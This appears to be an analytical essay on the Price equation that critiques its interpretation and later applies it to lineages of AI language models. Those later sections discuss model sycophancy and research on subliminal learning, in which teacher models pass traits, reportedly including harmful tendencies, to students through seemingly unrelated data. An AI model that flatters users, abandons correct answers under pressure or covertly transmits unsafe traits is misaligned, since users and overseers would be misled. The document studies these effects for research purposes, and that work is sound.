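Nettle describes DarwinTunes as an experiment that allowed selection but no bias in transmission. The mutations were indeed made without regard to what listeners liked, but their effects on a tune's appeal didn't have to average out to zero, because there are more ways to spoil a good tune than to improve it. The transmission term grew large enough to halt progress.

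Less faithful inheritance doesn't always hinder adaptation. Nakamura (2023) had human listeners evaluate machine-learning models that composed music. The models' styles could adapt to the listeners when new models inherited a blend of the statistics that represented their parents' styles. Blending keeps no parent's style intact, so selection here didn't depend on replicators.

Claidière and colleagues objected that DarwinTunes made selection look more important than it is in real music, because its only other source of change was rare, random mutation, whereas musicians change tunes often and in ways that follow psychological biases. They also pointed out that transmission chains had produced strikingly similar results with no selection at all. DarwinTunes therefore shows that listeners' choices can turn noise into something like music, but not that real music arose that way. Claidière and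 colleagues accepted that selection plays some part and called for studies of how strong selection and these biased changes are.

### Can culture adapt without selection?

Liane Gabora and Mike Steel went further in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection* (2021), where they claimed that adaptive changes can accumulate without any selection. They considered this relevant to both the origin of life and culture. Their model contains a population of identical, self-sustaining networks of chemical reactions. No network is born, dies or divides. Occasionally, something in the surroundings prompts one network to make a useful new product, which usually spreads to all the others before the next one appears. For culture, we can think of the networks as minds and the products as ideas.

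Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, reply that the result follows from the assumptions. Every new product in the model is beneficial, so the population can only get better. They compare the model to a standard model of infectious disease with no recovery. If a series of beneficial infections spread through a population, people's health would keep improving, but we wouldn't call the series of infections evolution. Gabora and Steel could call their result evolution because they had defined evolution as cumulative, adaptive change over time, which doesn't mention selection. When Zachar and colleagues added degradation and imperfect replication to the model, adaptive changes no longer accumulated.

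A small example shows where such changes go in the Price equation. Ten people practise a craft. Nine have a skill of 0, and the tenth has discovered a trick that raises skill to 1. By the next count, all ten have learned it, so the average has risen from 0.1 to 1. If each person counts as their own descendant, everyone has a fitness of 1, the selection term is zero, and the whole rise of 0.9 is in the transmission term. If the trick had instead lowered skill to −1 and spread just as easily, the transmission term would have been −0.9. There is improvement in Gabora and Steel's model because it contains only helpful tricks.

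We could also trace each person's later skill to whoever taught them the trick. The discoverer then has a fitness of 10 and the others have 0, which moves the entire 0.9 into the selection term. If people took up good and bad tricks equally readily, this still wouldn't be selection for skill in Price's sense, because fitness would be unrelated to skill over many tricks. If people notice which tricks work and adopt only those, there is real selection, but it is among tricks, and the population is no longer adapting without selection.

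Zachar and colleagues are right about the model, but culture could accumulate adaptive changes without selection among replicators, which they doubt could happen in nature. They argue that random changes are seldom improvements, and note that even Lamarck knew that people lose hair and teeth over a lifetime as well as gaining useful traits. But the changes that learners make on purpose aren't random. A cook who tastes a soup and adds salt is much more likely to improve it than not, and a series of such cooks could improve the recipe for generations even if each taught exactly one other.

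Whatever enabled the cooks to tell good soup from bad, such as experience or an evolved sense of taste, would then explain why the soup improved. Selection may well have shaped that sense of taste, but selection among recipes would have contributed nothing, however closely each recipe resembled the one before it.

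## If the equation is true by definition, what does it explain?

The Price equation is an identity, so it fits every case, whether a soup gets steadily better or steadily worse as it passes from cook to cook.

The equation holds even for unrelated numbers. Suppose we treat three lottery numbers, 7, 19 and 40, as the offspring of the three plants of heights 1, 2 and 3, assigning the 7 to the middle plant and the other two numbers to the tall one. The selection term is +0.667, just as it was with the real offspring. The transmission term is +19.333, and the sum is 20, which is the difference between the two averages. Nobody would conclude that selection for height helped to produce the lottery numbers. No data could violate the equation, so data that fit it aren't evidence that selection caused anything.

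Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, has criticised biologists' use of the equation since 2005. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012), which he wrote with three co-authors, compares the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent, which is always true but no help. The biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield took up the criticism in a book, warning that people who use the equation can think they have modelled something when they have only described it.

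Identities are also easy to make. Price turned the covariance into a slope times a variance by dividing and multiplying it by the variance. In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) instead divides and multiplies it by the product of Planck's constant and the number of times Denmark has won the Eurovision Song Contest. The result is as exact and general as Price's version, but its new coefficient means nothing.

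One serious alternative, derived by Frank, uses the offspring's trait values in the covariance and leaves the average difference between parents and offspring unweighted by fitness. If we set that difference to zero for the childless plant, the original three plants have a selection term of +0.533 and a transmission term of −0.133, compared with +0.667 and −0.267 in the standard equation. Both pairs add up to +0.4. Okasha prefers this version because fitness appears in only one of its terms. Frank uses both versions but notes a drawback of the unweighted one. If very sick individuals never reproduce, but would have abnormal offspring if they did, the unweighted average includes a bias that never occurs. As with the stray seed, the amount of change we attribute to selection depends on the formula we choose.

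### Covariances in data and in models

In probability theory, a covariance describes how two uncertain quantities tend to vary together across all possible outcomes, whereas the covariance in the Price equation describes only the actual outcome. Frank replies that Price made this clear, since he wrote about whole populations and not samples from them.

But complete records can still cover too few cases to support a general conclusion. Van Veelen imagines a genetic disorder that affects one birth in a million. A doctor may have records of every British child born with it between 2000 and 2005 and still have only a few cases, too few to judge the next patient's chances. Similarly, complete records of three plants give an exact covariance but are poor evidence of how height affects fitness.

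The difference also matters for forecasts. In another of van Veelen's examples, one of two parents carries a gene. The parent without the gene has either no offspring or two, with equal chances. The carrier has either one or three, also with equal chances, so the gene adds one offspring on average. Offspring are exact copies, so the transmission term is zero. The four possible outcomes are equally likely.

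| Offspring of non-carrier | Offspring of carrier | Mean fitness | Change in the gene's share | Slope of fitness on the gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.167 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | +0.1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.5 | +0.233 | 1 |

The variance of the gene among the parents is 0.25. In each of the four outcomes, the change equals the slope times 0.25, divided by mean fitness. The same calculation fails for the averages. It gives 1 × 0.25/1.5, or 0.167, but the average change is 0.233. (In a very large population, where chance evens out, 0.167 would be right.)

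Gardner's method of taking expectations avoids this error, because it divides each parent's offspring by the mean before averaging over the possible outcomes. It gives the correct 0.233. Van Veelen accepts this but considers it useless, because the slope then no longer measures what the gene does. With fitness measured this way, the slopes average 0.933, although the gene is worth exactly one offspring. (Van Veelen's own table has 0.316, which is an arithmetical slip.)

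Even without chance, the slope may not measure an effect. Suppose one copy of a gene adds a quarter of an offspring and two copies add nothing. If individuals mate at random, the gene spreads until it makes up half of the copies in the population. The slope in the Price equation is 0.5 minus the gene's frequency, so it is +0.4 when the gene is at 10% and −0.4 when it is at 90%. The slope always gives the correct direction of change, but it varies with the gene's frequency even though the effects of carrying one or two copies stay the same.

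Van Veelen had argued in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless unless we restrict how fitness can depend on the trait. The 2024 paper offers a remedy, which is a different equation for each assumed relation between trait and fitness. If p is an individual's dose of the gene (0, ½ or 1) and fitness depends on both p and p², then without any bias in transmission:

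**mean w × change in mean p = β₁ Var(p) + β₂ Cov(p, p²)**

In the example, β₁ is 1 and β₂ is −1 at every frequency. If fitness depends linearly on p, β₂ is zero and the equation reduces to Price's version. All of these equations are identities and fit any data, so researchers have to use ordinary statistics to choose among them. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, extends the method to Hamilton's condition for altruism to spread. A commentary, *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that the new version doesn't predict the outcome of selection either. Its advantage is that its coefficients describe the interaction between individuals.

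Gardner is still right that the Price equation doesn't assume a straight line. Van Veelen objects to treating the slope as the effect of the trait.

### From one generation to the next

The equation can't predict a second generation from the first. Suppose two gardens each start with three plants, of heights 1, 2 and 3, which leave 0, 1 and 2 offspring respectively. In one garden the offspring copy their parents exactly, giving heights of 2, 3 and 3. In the other, the tallest plant's offspring have heights of 2 and 4, giving 2, 2 and 4 overall. In both gardens the selection term is +0.667, the transmission term is zero, and the average height rises from 2 to 2.667.

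If each plant again leaves one fewer offspring than its height, the next selection term is +0.133 in the first garden and +0.533 in the second, because the second has four times the variance. If the weather changed to favour short plants, both terms would be negative.

Applying the Price equation to squared distances from the mean gives an equation for the new variance. *On the scope of applicability of the models of Darwinian dynamics* (2023) explains that this equation requires the third moment (a measure of how lopsided the distribution is), the equation for the third moment requires the fourth, and so on. Biologists call this problem dynamic insufficiency. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits Lewontin with noticing it first.

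An extra assumption can end the chain. If heights always follow a bell curve, their mean and variance determine the whole distribution. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) makes such assumptions, so it can follow a population with just those two numbers. The breeder's equation predicted gains over ten generations only because we assumed S and b stayed constant, which the Price equation doesn't guarantee.

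Frank argues that dynamic sufficiency depends on the assumptions, not on the equation. With the same assumptions as a standard genetic model, the Price equation can predict change in the population just as far ahead. Van Veelen and colleagues made almost the same argument in 2012 but presented it as a correction of Frank, who complained that they were repeating his point from 1995.

Van Veelen adds that people often call the equation dynamically insufficient for a different reason: the slope changes with the gene's frequency, as it did for the gene that helps only in single copies. Van Veelen thinks a changing slope is a sign that they have assumed the wrong relation between trait and fitness.

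### What Frank and Gardner claim for it

Frank accepts that the equation is a tautology. As far as he knows, he was the first to call it one, in 1995, when he also wrote that it solves no problem that other methods can't. He thinks it is useful in the same way as other mathematical equivalences. For example, writing 1729 as 1 + 12³ doesn't change the number, but it makes it obvious that 1729 is one more than a cube.

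He distinguishes two ways of using the equation. We can assume fitnesses and differences between parents and offspring, and use them to predict the next generation. These predictions are only as good as the assumptions. Or we can start with both generations and the pedigree, and work out the fitnesses, which summarises what happened. If we calculate a plant's fitness by counting its offspring, we can't then use that fitness to explain why it had so many.

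Gardner answers the football joke by pointing out that a child learning the game might ask how a team wins, and needs to hear that it has to score more goals than the other side. He argues that the Price equation similarly defines selection, and that a model with special assumptions cannot, because selection also occurs where those assumptions don't hold. Anyone using the definition has to specify what is being selected, in which population, for which character, and what counts as fitness. A covariance counts as selection only if one of the variables is a growth factor that turns shares of one population into shares of the next. Height and leaf width may covary among plants, but neither is such a factor.

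Philosophers have compared the equation to parts of physics. Luque and Baravalle (2021), in *The Mirror of Physics*, liken it to Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. On its own, that law does little more than define force. It becomes useful when combined with specific laws, such as Hooke's law for the force of a spring, and it guided physicists in looking for them. *The Value of Price* compares the equation to Galileo's kinematics, which describes how bodies move without explaining why, and concludes that the equation isn't explanatory in itself. On either comparison, the explanation of evolutionary change comes from specific models.

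Gardner's main example of the equation's value is the long dispute over altruism. Some biologists thought altruism evolved because it helps relatives, and others because it helps groups. Gardner credits the equation with largely resolving the dispute by showing that the two accounts divide the same covariance in different ways. In a 2012 paper, van Veelen and colleagues found that the two accounts were not equivalent in a simple model, though they added that extra assumptions can typically repair such results. Their paper challenged results by the biologist David Queller, and *Queller's separation condition explained and defended* replied by analysing the same model in the way Queller had intended.

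Frank and Gardner have a good answer to the charge that a tautology must be useless, and Frank's answer on dynamic insufficiency is convincing. But a definition of selection can't show that selection caused a particular change, and neither of them claims it can. Their replies also don't show that the slope measures an effect of the trait.

### Adding a cause

Four plants grow in a field with a dry half and a wet half.

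| Plant | Soil | Height | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | dry | 1 | 0 |
| B | dry | 2 | 0 |
| C | wet | 2 | 2 |
| D | wet | 3 | 2 |

The selection term for height is +0.5, and the slope is 1, so an extra unit of height goes with an extra offspring, as it did for the original three plants. But B is taller than A and has no more offspring, and D is taller than C and has no more offspring. Suppose water makes plants taller and more fertile, and height itself has no effect on fertility.

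Frank describes the usual way to separate such influences, a form of path analysis. We add the other factor, y, to the formula for fitness, with separate coefficients for height (β₁) and for y (β₂). The covariance then splits into two parts:

**Cov(w, z) = β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Cov(y, z)**

We score dry soil as 0 and wet soil as 1. Wet soil adds two offspring and height adds none, so β₂ is 2 and β₁ is 0. The covariance of water and height is 0.25, so water accounts for the whole selection term of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

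Van Veelen calculates that leaving out the other factor gives a slope of β₁ + β₂ Cov(y, z)/Var(z), which here is 0 + 2 × 0.25/0.5 = 1. If the wet plants were no taller than the dry ones, the slope would be 0, even though height and water would have the same effects as before.

Mistaking the slope for an effect of height can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose water accounts for half the variance in height and genes for the other half, and that all the offspring grow in equally moist soil. The resemblance slope is 0.5, so the breeder's equation predicts that average height will rise by 0.25, but it doesn't change. Among plants in wet soil, C is short and D is tall, so together the two parents have average genes for height.

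The regression doesn't show what causes what. Tall plants might shade the ground and keep it moist, and the moisture might make them fertile. Height would then affect fitness, but only through water, and β₁ would still be 0. To find out, a gardener could trim some plants at random. If their soil dried out and they left fewer offspring, height would affect fitness, assuming that trimming does no other harm.

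*The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* attributes much confusion to careless thinking about how statistical formulas relate to causes. Some forms of the Price equation can be read causally, but only under conditions that come from a causal model, which specifies which factors affect which others. For the plants, the model would have to include water and specify whether water affects height or height affects water. The gardener's trimming would test the model.

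### The force-metric-bias law

The equation's generality extends well beyond populations that reproduce. Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law of Algorithmic Learning*, uses it to derive a formula that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

**Δθ = Mf + b + ξ**

Here θ (theta) is a trait or a list of traits. In machine learning, the traits are usually a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

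The force, f, is the slope of performance on the trait, which is 1 for the original three plants. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the average. With one trait, M is the variance, which is 0.667 for the plants, so Mf is the familiar selection term. With several traits, M is a table of their variances and covariances. Selecting for gold also raised the silver content of the prospector's pile because the two metals covaried.

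The bias, b, is the transmission term. Frank splits it into the average change regardless of performance and an extra part that arises when successful members change differently from the others. For the plants, each part is −0.133 if we again set the childless plant's change to zero. If we set it to −0.4, the first part becomes −0.267 and the second becomes zero. The total is −0.267 either way, but the split depends on the change we assign to a plant that had no offspring.

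The last term, ξ (xi), is random noise that averages zero. Frank adds it separately because the Price equation already accounts for all the change that occurred. The term helps describe algorithms that make random moves to explore.

Programmers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which moves the parameters in whichever direction improves performance. Suppose there is one parameter, θ, with a value of 3, and performance is −θ², so the best value is 0. The slope at 3 is −6. If the programmer sets M to 0.1, the parameter moves by −0.6, to 2.4. Newton's method sets M to the inverse of the curvature, which is ½ here, so the parameter moves by −3 and reaches the best value in one step. Some algorithms also have momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement and belongs in b. Adam, a common method for neural networks, combines momentum with an M that adapts during training.

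A single parameter value has no variance, so M can't be a variance in these cases. Frank gets from populations to single values by letting the values in a population move closer together until the regression slope becomes an ordinary gradient. Another measure of curvature then replaces the variance. He argues that the movement depends only on the terms of the formula, not on whether they came from a population. But his formula attributes the whole change from 3 to 2.4 to the force, while the ordinary Price equation attributes it to transmission, because the selection term is zero, as with Arthur's lock.

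*The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) shows that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, fits the original equation directly. Suppose a coin either always lands tails, is fair, or always lands heads, and we consider the three possibilities equally likely. We toss it once and get heads. The probabilities of this result under the three hypotheses are 0, 0.5 and 1. Dividing them by their average gives 0, 1 and 2, the same values as the fitnesses of the three plants. The hypotheses now have probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and our estimate of the chance of heads on the next toss has risen from 0.5 to 0.833. The hypotheses themselves haven't changed, so the selection term accounts for the whole rise.

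Frank describes his law as "simply a notational partition of change", not an empirical hypothesis. In 2018 he said his broader claims that many sciences share a common structure were conjectures. The shared form may help researchers carry ideas from one field to another. But an equation that covers plants, beliefs about a coin and the training of a single network can't show which kind of process is at work. This weakens Hendrycks's appeal to the Price equation, since a change in AI systems would fit the equation whether the systems had evolved, learned or been redesigned.

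The difference is where the terms come from. In a population of plants, M is the variation that happens to exist, and the slope reflects which plants left more offspring. In gradient descent, a programmer chooses how to set M, and the program calculates the slope before changing the parameters.

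## How can the equation be applied to successive AI model versions?

Gradient descent changes one network at a time, so the ordinary Price equation puts all the progress in the transmission term. A series of models can have a selection term as well, because developers build on some models more than others.

Suppose three models flatter the user in 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers, and developers build one successor from the first, two from the second and three from the third. Average flattery is 20% and average fitness is 2. The covariance is (10 + 40 + 90)/3 − 2 × 20, or 6.67, and dividing it by average fitness gives a selection term of +3.33 percentage points.

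Suppose also that the developers train every successor to flatter 5 points less than its ancestor. The transmission term is then −5. The six successors flatter in 5%, 15%, 15%, 25%, 25% and 25% of their answers, an average of 18.33%, so flattery has fallen by 1.67 points. The transmission term contains the effect of the developers' design work, which here outweighs selection. Selection still limited the fall, which would have been the full 5 points if each model had had two successors.

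Whether that difference lasts depends on how the developers change the models. If they lower every model's flattery rate by 5 points, the resemblance slope is 1 and the successors differ from each other as much as their ancestors did, even though no successor matches its ancestor. If they instead train every successor to flatter in 10% of its answers, the slope is 0. The selection term is still +3.33, but the transmission term is −13.33, and the average ends up at 10% whichever models they started from.

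The selection term can be positive even if developers didn't choose models for their flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured a related trait, sycophantic agreement, which is how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Larger and more capable models often did this more. Developers who build on the most capable model may therefore select for sycophantic agreement without wanting it, much as the prospector selected for silver.

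### Models, releases and running copies

The flattery example treats each model as one member of the population, as does *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026). In that paper, an "organism" is a trained model with frozen weights (the parameters that training produced), and the population is all existing models and their variants. An analyst could instead count only released versions, or count every running copy separately.

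The choice of population can move a change from one term to the other. Suppose a company's current model flatters in 25% of its answers. The company trains three candidates from it, which flatter in 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers, and releases the first. If the population includes only released versions, it has one member before and one after, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −15 percentage points. If it includes every trained model, training lowers the average from 25% to 20%, a transmission term of −5 points, and picking the best candidate lowers it from 20% to 10%, a selection term of −10 points. An outsider who sees only the releases can't separate the two terms.

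All running copies of a model have the same weights. Between releases, the average value of a trait across running copies of all models changes mainly because companies start more copies of some models and shut down copies of others, which is selection with almost perfect copying. Copies of the same model can still behave differently if they receive different instructions.

### Counting models, users or computing time

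The definition of fitness is just as open to choice. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the leading platform for sharing open models. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, has 18 direct descendants, of which five are fine-tuned (trained further on new data) and 13 are quantised (stored with less precise parameters to save memory). Including later generations, it has 146 descendants. Granite's fitness is therefore 5, 18 or 146, depending on whether we count only fine-tuned direct descendants, all direct descendants or all generations. Across the whole platform, the model with the most direct descendants was an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, but the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images.

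The measure of fitness also has to match the population. If fitness is growth in users, a model with more users has to count for more in the starting population. The table applies three measures to the flattery example, with invented figures for users and computing time. It lists shares for the models that flatter in 10%, 20% and 30% of answers, in that order, and then for their successors.

| What we count | Shares before (%) | Shares after (%) | Selection term | Transmission term | Average flattery (%) |
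|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 33, 33, 33 | 17, 33, 50 | +3.33 | −5 | 20 to 18.33 |
| Users | 60, 30, 10 | 75, 20, 5 | −2 | −5 | 15 to 8 |
| Computing time | 20, 30, 50 | 20, 30, 50 | 0 | −5 | 23 to 18 |

All three rows describe the same nine models. Selection favours flattery if we count models, works against it if we count users and has no effect on it if we count computing time. The rows are all correct, but they measure different things. The first shows what kind of model developers build on, and the second shows how much flattery people encounter.

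The trait must be defined and measured just as carefully. Blank and colleagues distinguish agreement from sycophantic praise, and a model could score high on one but low on the other. If the three models had agreement rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, the reverse of their order for flattery, the selection term for agreement among models would be −3.33. Even for a single trait, every model must take the same test. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions that all their models answered correctly at first, and 11 ways for the user to object, because a forceful objection changes more answers than a mild one.

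### Routes of descent

Developers can base a new model on an old one in several ways, and each passes on something different.

| Route | What the new model receives |
|---|---|
| Copied weights | Every parameter, so it behaves the same way under the same instructions |
| Fine-tuning | The old model's parameters as a starting point, which further training changes |
| Merging | A combination of the parameters of two or more models |
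| Distillation | The old model's probabilities for each next word, as a target to imitate |
| Training on output | Text that the old model wrote, as examples to imitate |
| Reused data or architecture | The same materials or design, but nothing that the old model itself learned |

(Many researchers use "distillation" for training on a model's text as well as on its probabilities.)

Fine-tuning gives the clearest line of descent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents fine-tuning descent as a tree in which every model except the original has exactly one parent. A merged model has several parents and doesn't fit such a tree, so an analyst has to divide the credit for it among its parents or count the parent-offspring links.

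Sharing weights doesn't guarantee that parent and child share a trait. Blank and colleagues studied a stage of preference training in which developers train a model to favour one answer over another. OLMo 3 7B began the stage with an agreement rate of 12%. The rate rose to 35% when a large Qwen model had written the favoured answers and a small one the rejected answers, and fell to 0.6% when the two sets of answers were swapped.

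The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as prone to agreement as the small one, though the training pairs contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. If we trace descent by weights, both students have the same parent, and the transmission term is +23 points for one and −11.4 for the other. OLMo 3's developers didn't intend to increase agreement when they paired the two Qwen models this way, so the transmission term includes side effects as well as intended changes. If we trace descent by output, one ancestor is a model that the student learned not to resemble.

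A model trained on another model's output can pick up its way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examined a coding model trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solving software problems. The trained model used every kind of action that Claude did, but relied more heavily on a few of them.

Reusing data or architecture is a weaker kind of descent. Godfrey-Smith's example of thumbs suggests testing whether a change to the earlier model would reappear in the later one. If developers train a new model from scratch on an old model's dataset, both models may flatter users because of that dataset, but a change made to the old model by later fine-tuning would not reach the new one. Hendrycks counts such cases as retention, and they do involve resemblance. But it would be more natural to treat the datasets as the population, since developers copy those.

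The choice of route can change the result even when the records are complete. In the flattery example, suppose one of the successors that flatter in 25% of answers started from the weights of the least flattering model, and developers then fine-tuned it on answers from the most flattering one. The original calculation traced it to the model that wrote the answers. If we trace it to the source of its weights instead, each of the three ancestors has two successors, so the selection term falls from +3.33 to zero. The transmission term becomes −1.67.

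### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing metadata, such as the licence, task and languages listed for each model. They found that fine-tuned models resembled their relatives more than they resembled models picked at random. But two models with the same parent were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child.

Random copying errors would normally make a child more similar to its parent than to its sibling, because it would differ from its parent by one set of errors and from its sibling by two. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent if their changes lean in the same direction, as in the flattery example, where the three successors of the most flattering model all flatter in 25% of their answers and their parent flatters in 30%.

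The individual traits also changed in consistent directions. Child and parent had different licences in 15% of about 320,000 cases and different tasks in 23%. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms, and lists of supported languages shrank toward English alone. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from higher to lower, and 84% of them did. If changes had been equally common in both directions, no ranking could have accounted for much more than half.

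One of their results comes close to being the transmission term of the Price equation. On average across parent-child pairs, the description on the child model's page was about 5,000 characters shorter than the one on its parent's page. Averaging over pairs gives the same weighting as the transmission term.

We can also make a rough guess at the selection term. Parents' descriptions were about twice as long as their children's, or around 10,000 characters, while the platform average was about 3,600. Models with long descriptions therefore seem to have more children, so the selection term is probably positive, while the transmission term is negative. Description length need not be the reason people choose a model, since large companies may both write long descriptions and release the models that others build on. The platform average also includes the children, so these figures don't properly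 compare the population before and after selection.

All of this evidence concerns what developers write about their models, so researchers have to test the models' behaviour to find out whether it is inherited. Siblings may look alike partly because of how the platform keeps records. For example, both carry a tag that names their parent, and the parent doesn't. The pattern also appeared in the free-text descriptions, but software writes many of those automatically. The study included only the relationships that developers had reported, so it treated two Qwen 1.5 models of different sizes from the same series as unrelated.

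### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeated part of it:

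1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers.
4. A control student trains on numbers from a model that never had the trait.

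When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than the control student does. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency toward harmful behaviour.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect for animals in an open Qwen model, but its strength varied widely. In Qwen, when the teacher preferred Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. When the teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, the students named those animals less often than the control did. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers. A Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait.

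Because of subliminal learning, a pedigree used in a Price analysis has to record which models produced the training data. Someone reading the number sequences could not tell that the student had a second ancestor, the model that generated them, or which animal that model preferred.

The original experiments suggested that the teacher and student had to start from the same model or very similar ones. There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If the two start with the same parameters, a small enough training step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, can't move the student away from the teacher. Later attempts to pass traits between different models through unrelated data mostly supported this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass through numbers between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.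 *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters could pass to a student through answers to unrelated questions, but not when the student came from a different base model.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained thousands of small students and counted those that named the target animal more often than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, and the typical gain was 35 percentage points. When the two models had started from different parameters and seen their training data in a different order, 19% met it, and the typical gain was 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, preferences also passed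 between different models, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

The effect also depends on the training method. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at a certain adapter size, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the parameters, though in a far smaller model. The title therefore seems too strong, but Nief and colleagues have good evidence that the effect through numbers is fragile.

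### How large is the resemblance slope?

Ordinary distillation gives a better idea of what developers might pass on by accident, because developers rarely train models on strings of numbers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen model that differed in how often they put human safety ahead of a business goal. One avoided harm in 25% of test scenarios and the other in 56%. Both then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none about safety, and other models were trained on the correct answers. The 31-point gap between the teachers became 28 points in one student model and 23 in another.

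The resemblance slopes for these students are therefore about 0.88 and 0.75, even though they received none of the teachers' weights. These were the two largest gaps among three student models, and a different pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, had weaker effects. The trait also passed on more reliably than a closely related one, compliance with openly harmful requests, which didn't depend consistently on which teacher a student had.

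König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) directly calculated something close to this slope in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They altered teacher models' behaviour by different amounts and measured what share of the change reached students through harmless data. In a Qwen model, the share rose with the size of the change, up to 0.61. In a Llama model, it was 0.25 to 0.32 for large changes, but smaller ones hardly reached the student. Inheritance in these models was not linear, so a slope measured on extreme teachers could badly overstate how much ordinary differences between models persist.

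### Inheritance over many generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on number sequences from the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

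Every generation restarted from the base model, so the baseline was fixed. If each step had preserved 55.6% of the trait, only 0.3% would have been left after ten steps, but the later steps preserved about 90% each on average. The first step may have lost more because the teachers had learned from text about owls, while their students learned from numbers. If developers also selected models at every step, the greatest possible gain with a fixed baseline would be 1.25 times S at a slope of 0.556 and 9 times S at a slope of 0.9.

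Vo and colleagues didn't select among models, so the whole decline was in the transmission term, as in the transmission chains with people. The figures come from only three chains, and the researchers chose two of the teachers because most of their output survived the filter.

The results also depended on the instructions given during the test. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that the models had trained with, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but measurements of the models' internal activity still detected the trait. An analyst who tested the models only without those instructions would have recorded a trait value of zero for all of them.

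*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested similar chains with seven traits, including sycophancy, but used text that displayed the trait openly. When each generation restarted from the original model, traits mostly faded or held steady. One trait lasted at least 20 generations when the models had enough text to learn from. Traits rarely grew stronger, and when they did, the writing usually became less coherent.

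Traits grew reliably only under preference training in which each generation started from its predecessor's weights and learned to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's. The baseline then moves with the population, and the transmission term keeps adding to the trait. Such a lineage could become steadily more extreme even without selection among models. Whether developers start each version from the last one or from an earlier base model may therefore matter as much as how closely one version resembles the next.

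### What a real analysis would need

A Price analysis of flattery in AI models would need several kinds of data:

- a list of every model in the population at the earlier date, including those that nobody built on
- a record of the models whose weights or output went into each later model, with a rule for dividing the credit
- a measure of fitness that matches the population
- results from the same flattery test, under the same instructions, for all the earlier and later models

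Models without successors are easy to overlook, but leaving them out changes the covariance. Adding a fourth model that flattered in 40% of its answers and had no successors would have changed the selection term from +3.33 to −1.67. Many such models are probably candidates that companies trained but never released.

The version of the equation also has to suit the population. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) used the ordinary Price equation because its populations had no immigration or recombination. Developers train some AI models from scratch, which resembles immigration, and merge others, which resembles recombination, so an analyst would need one of the extended versions.

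Software can help fill gaps in the pedigree. *LLM DNA* (2025) built an evolutionary tree of 305 language models from similarities in how they function. But using such a tree to measure inheritance risks circular reasoning. If we identify a model's parent as the most similar earlier model, parents and children will resemble each other whether or not the child inherited anything.

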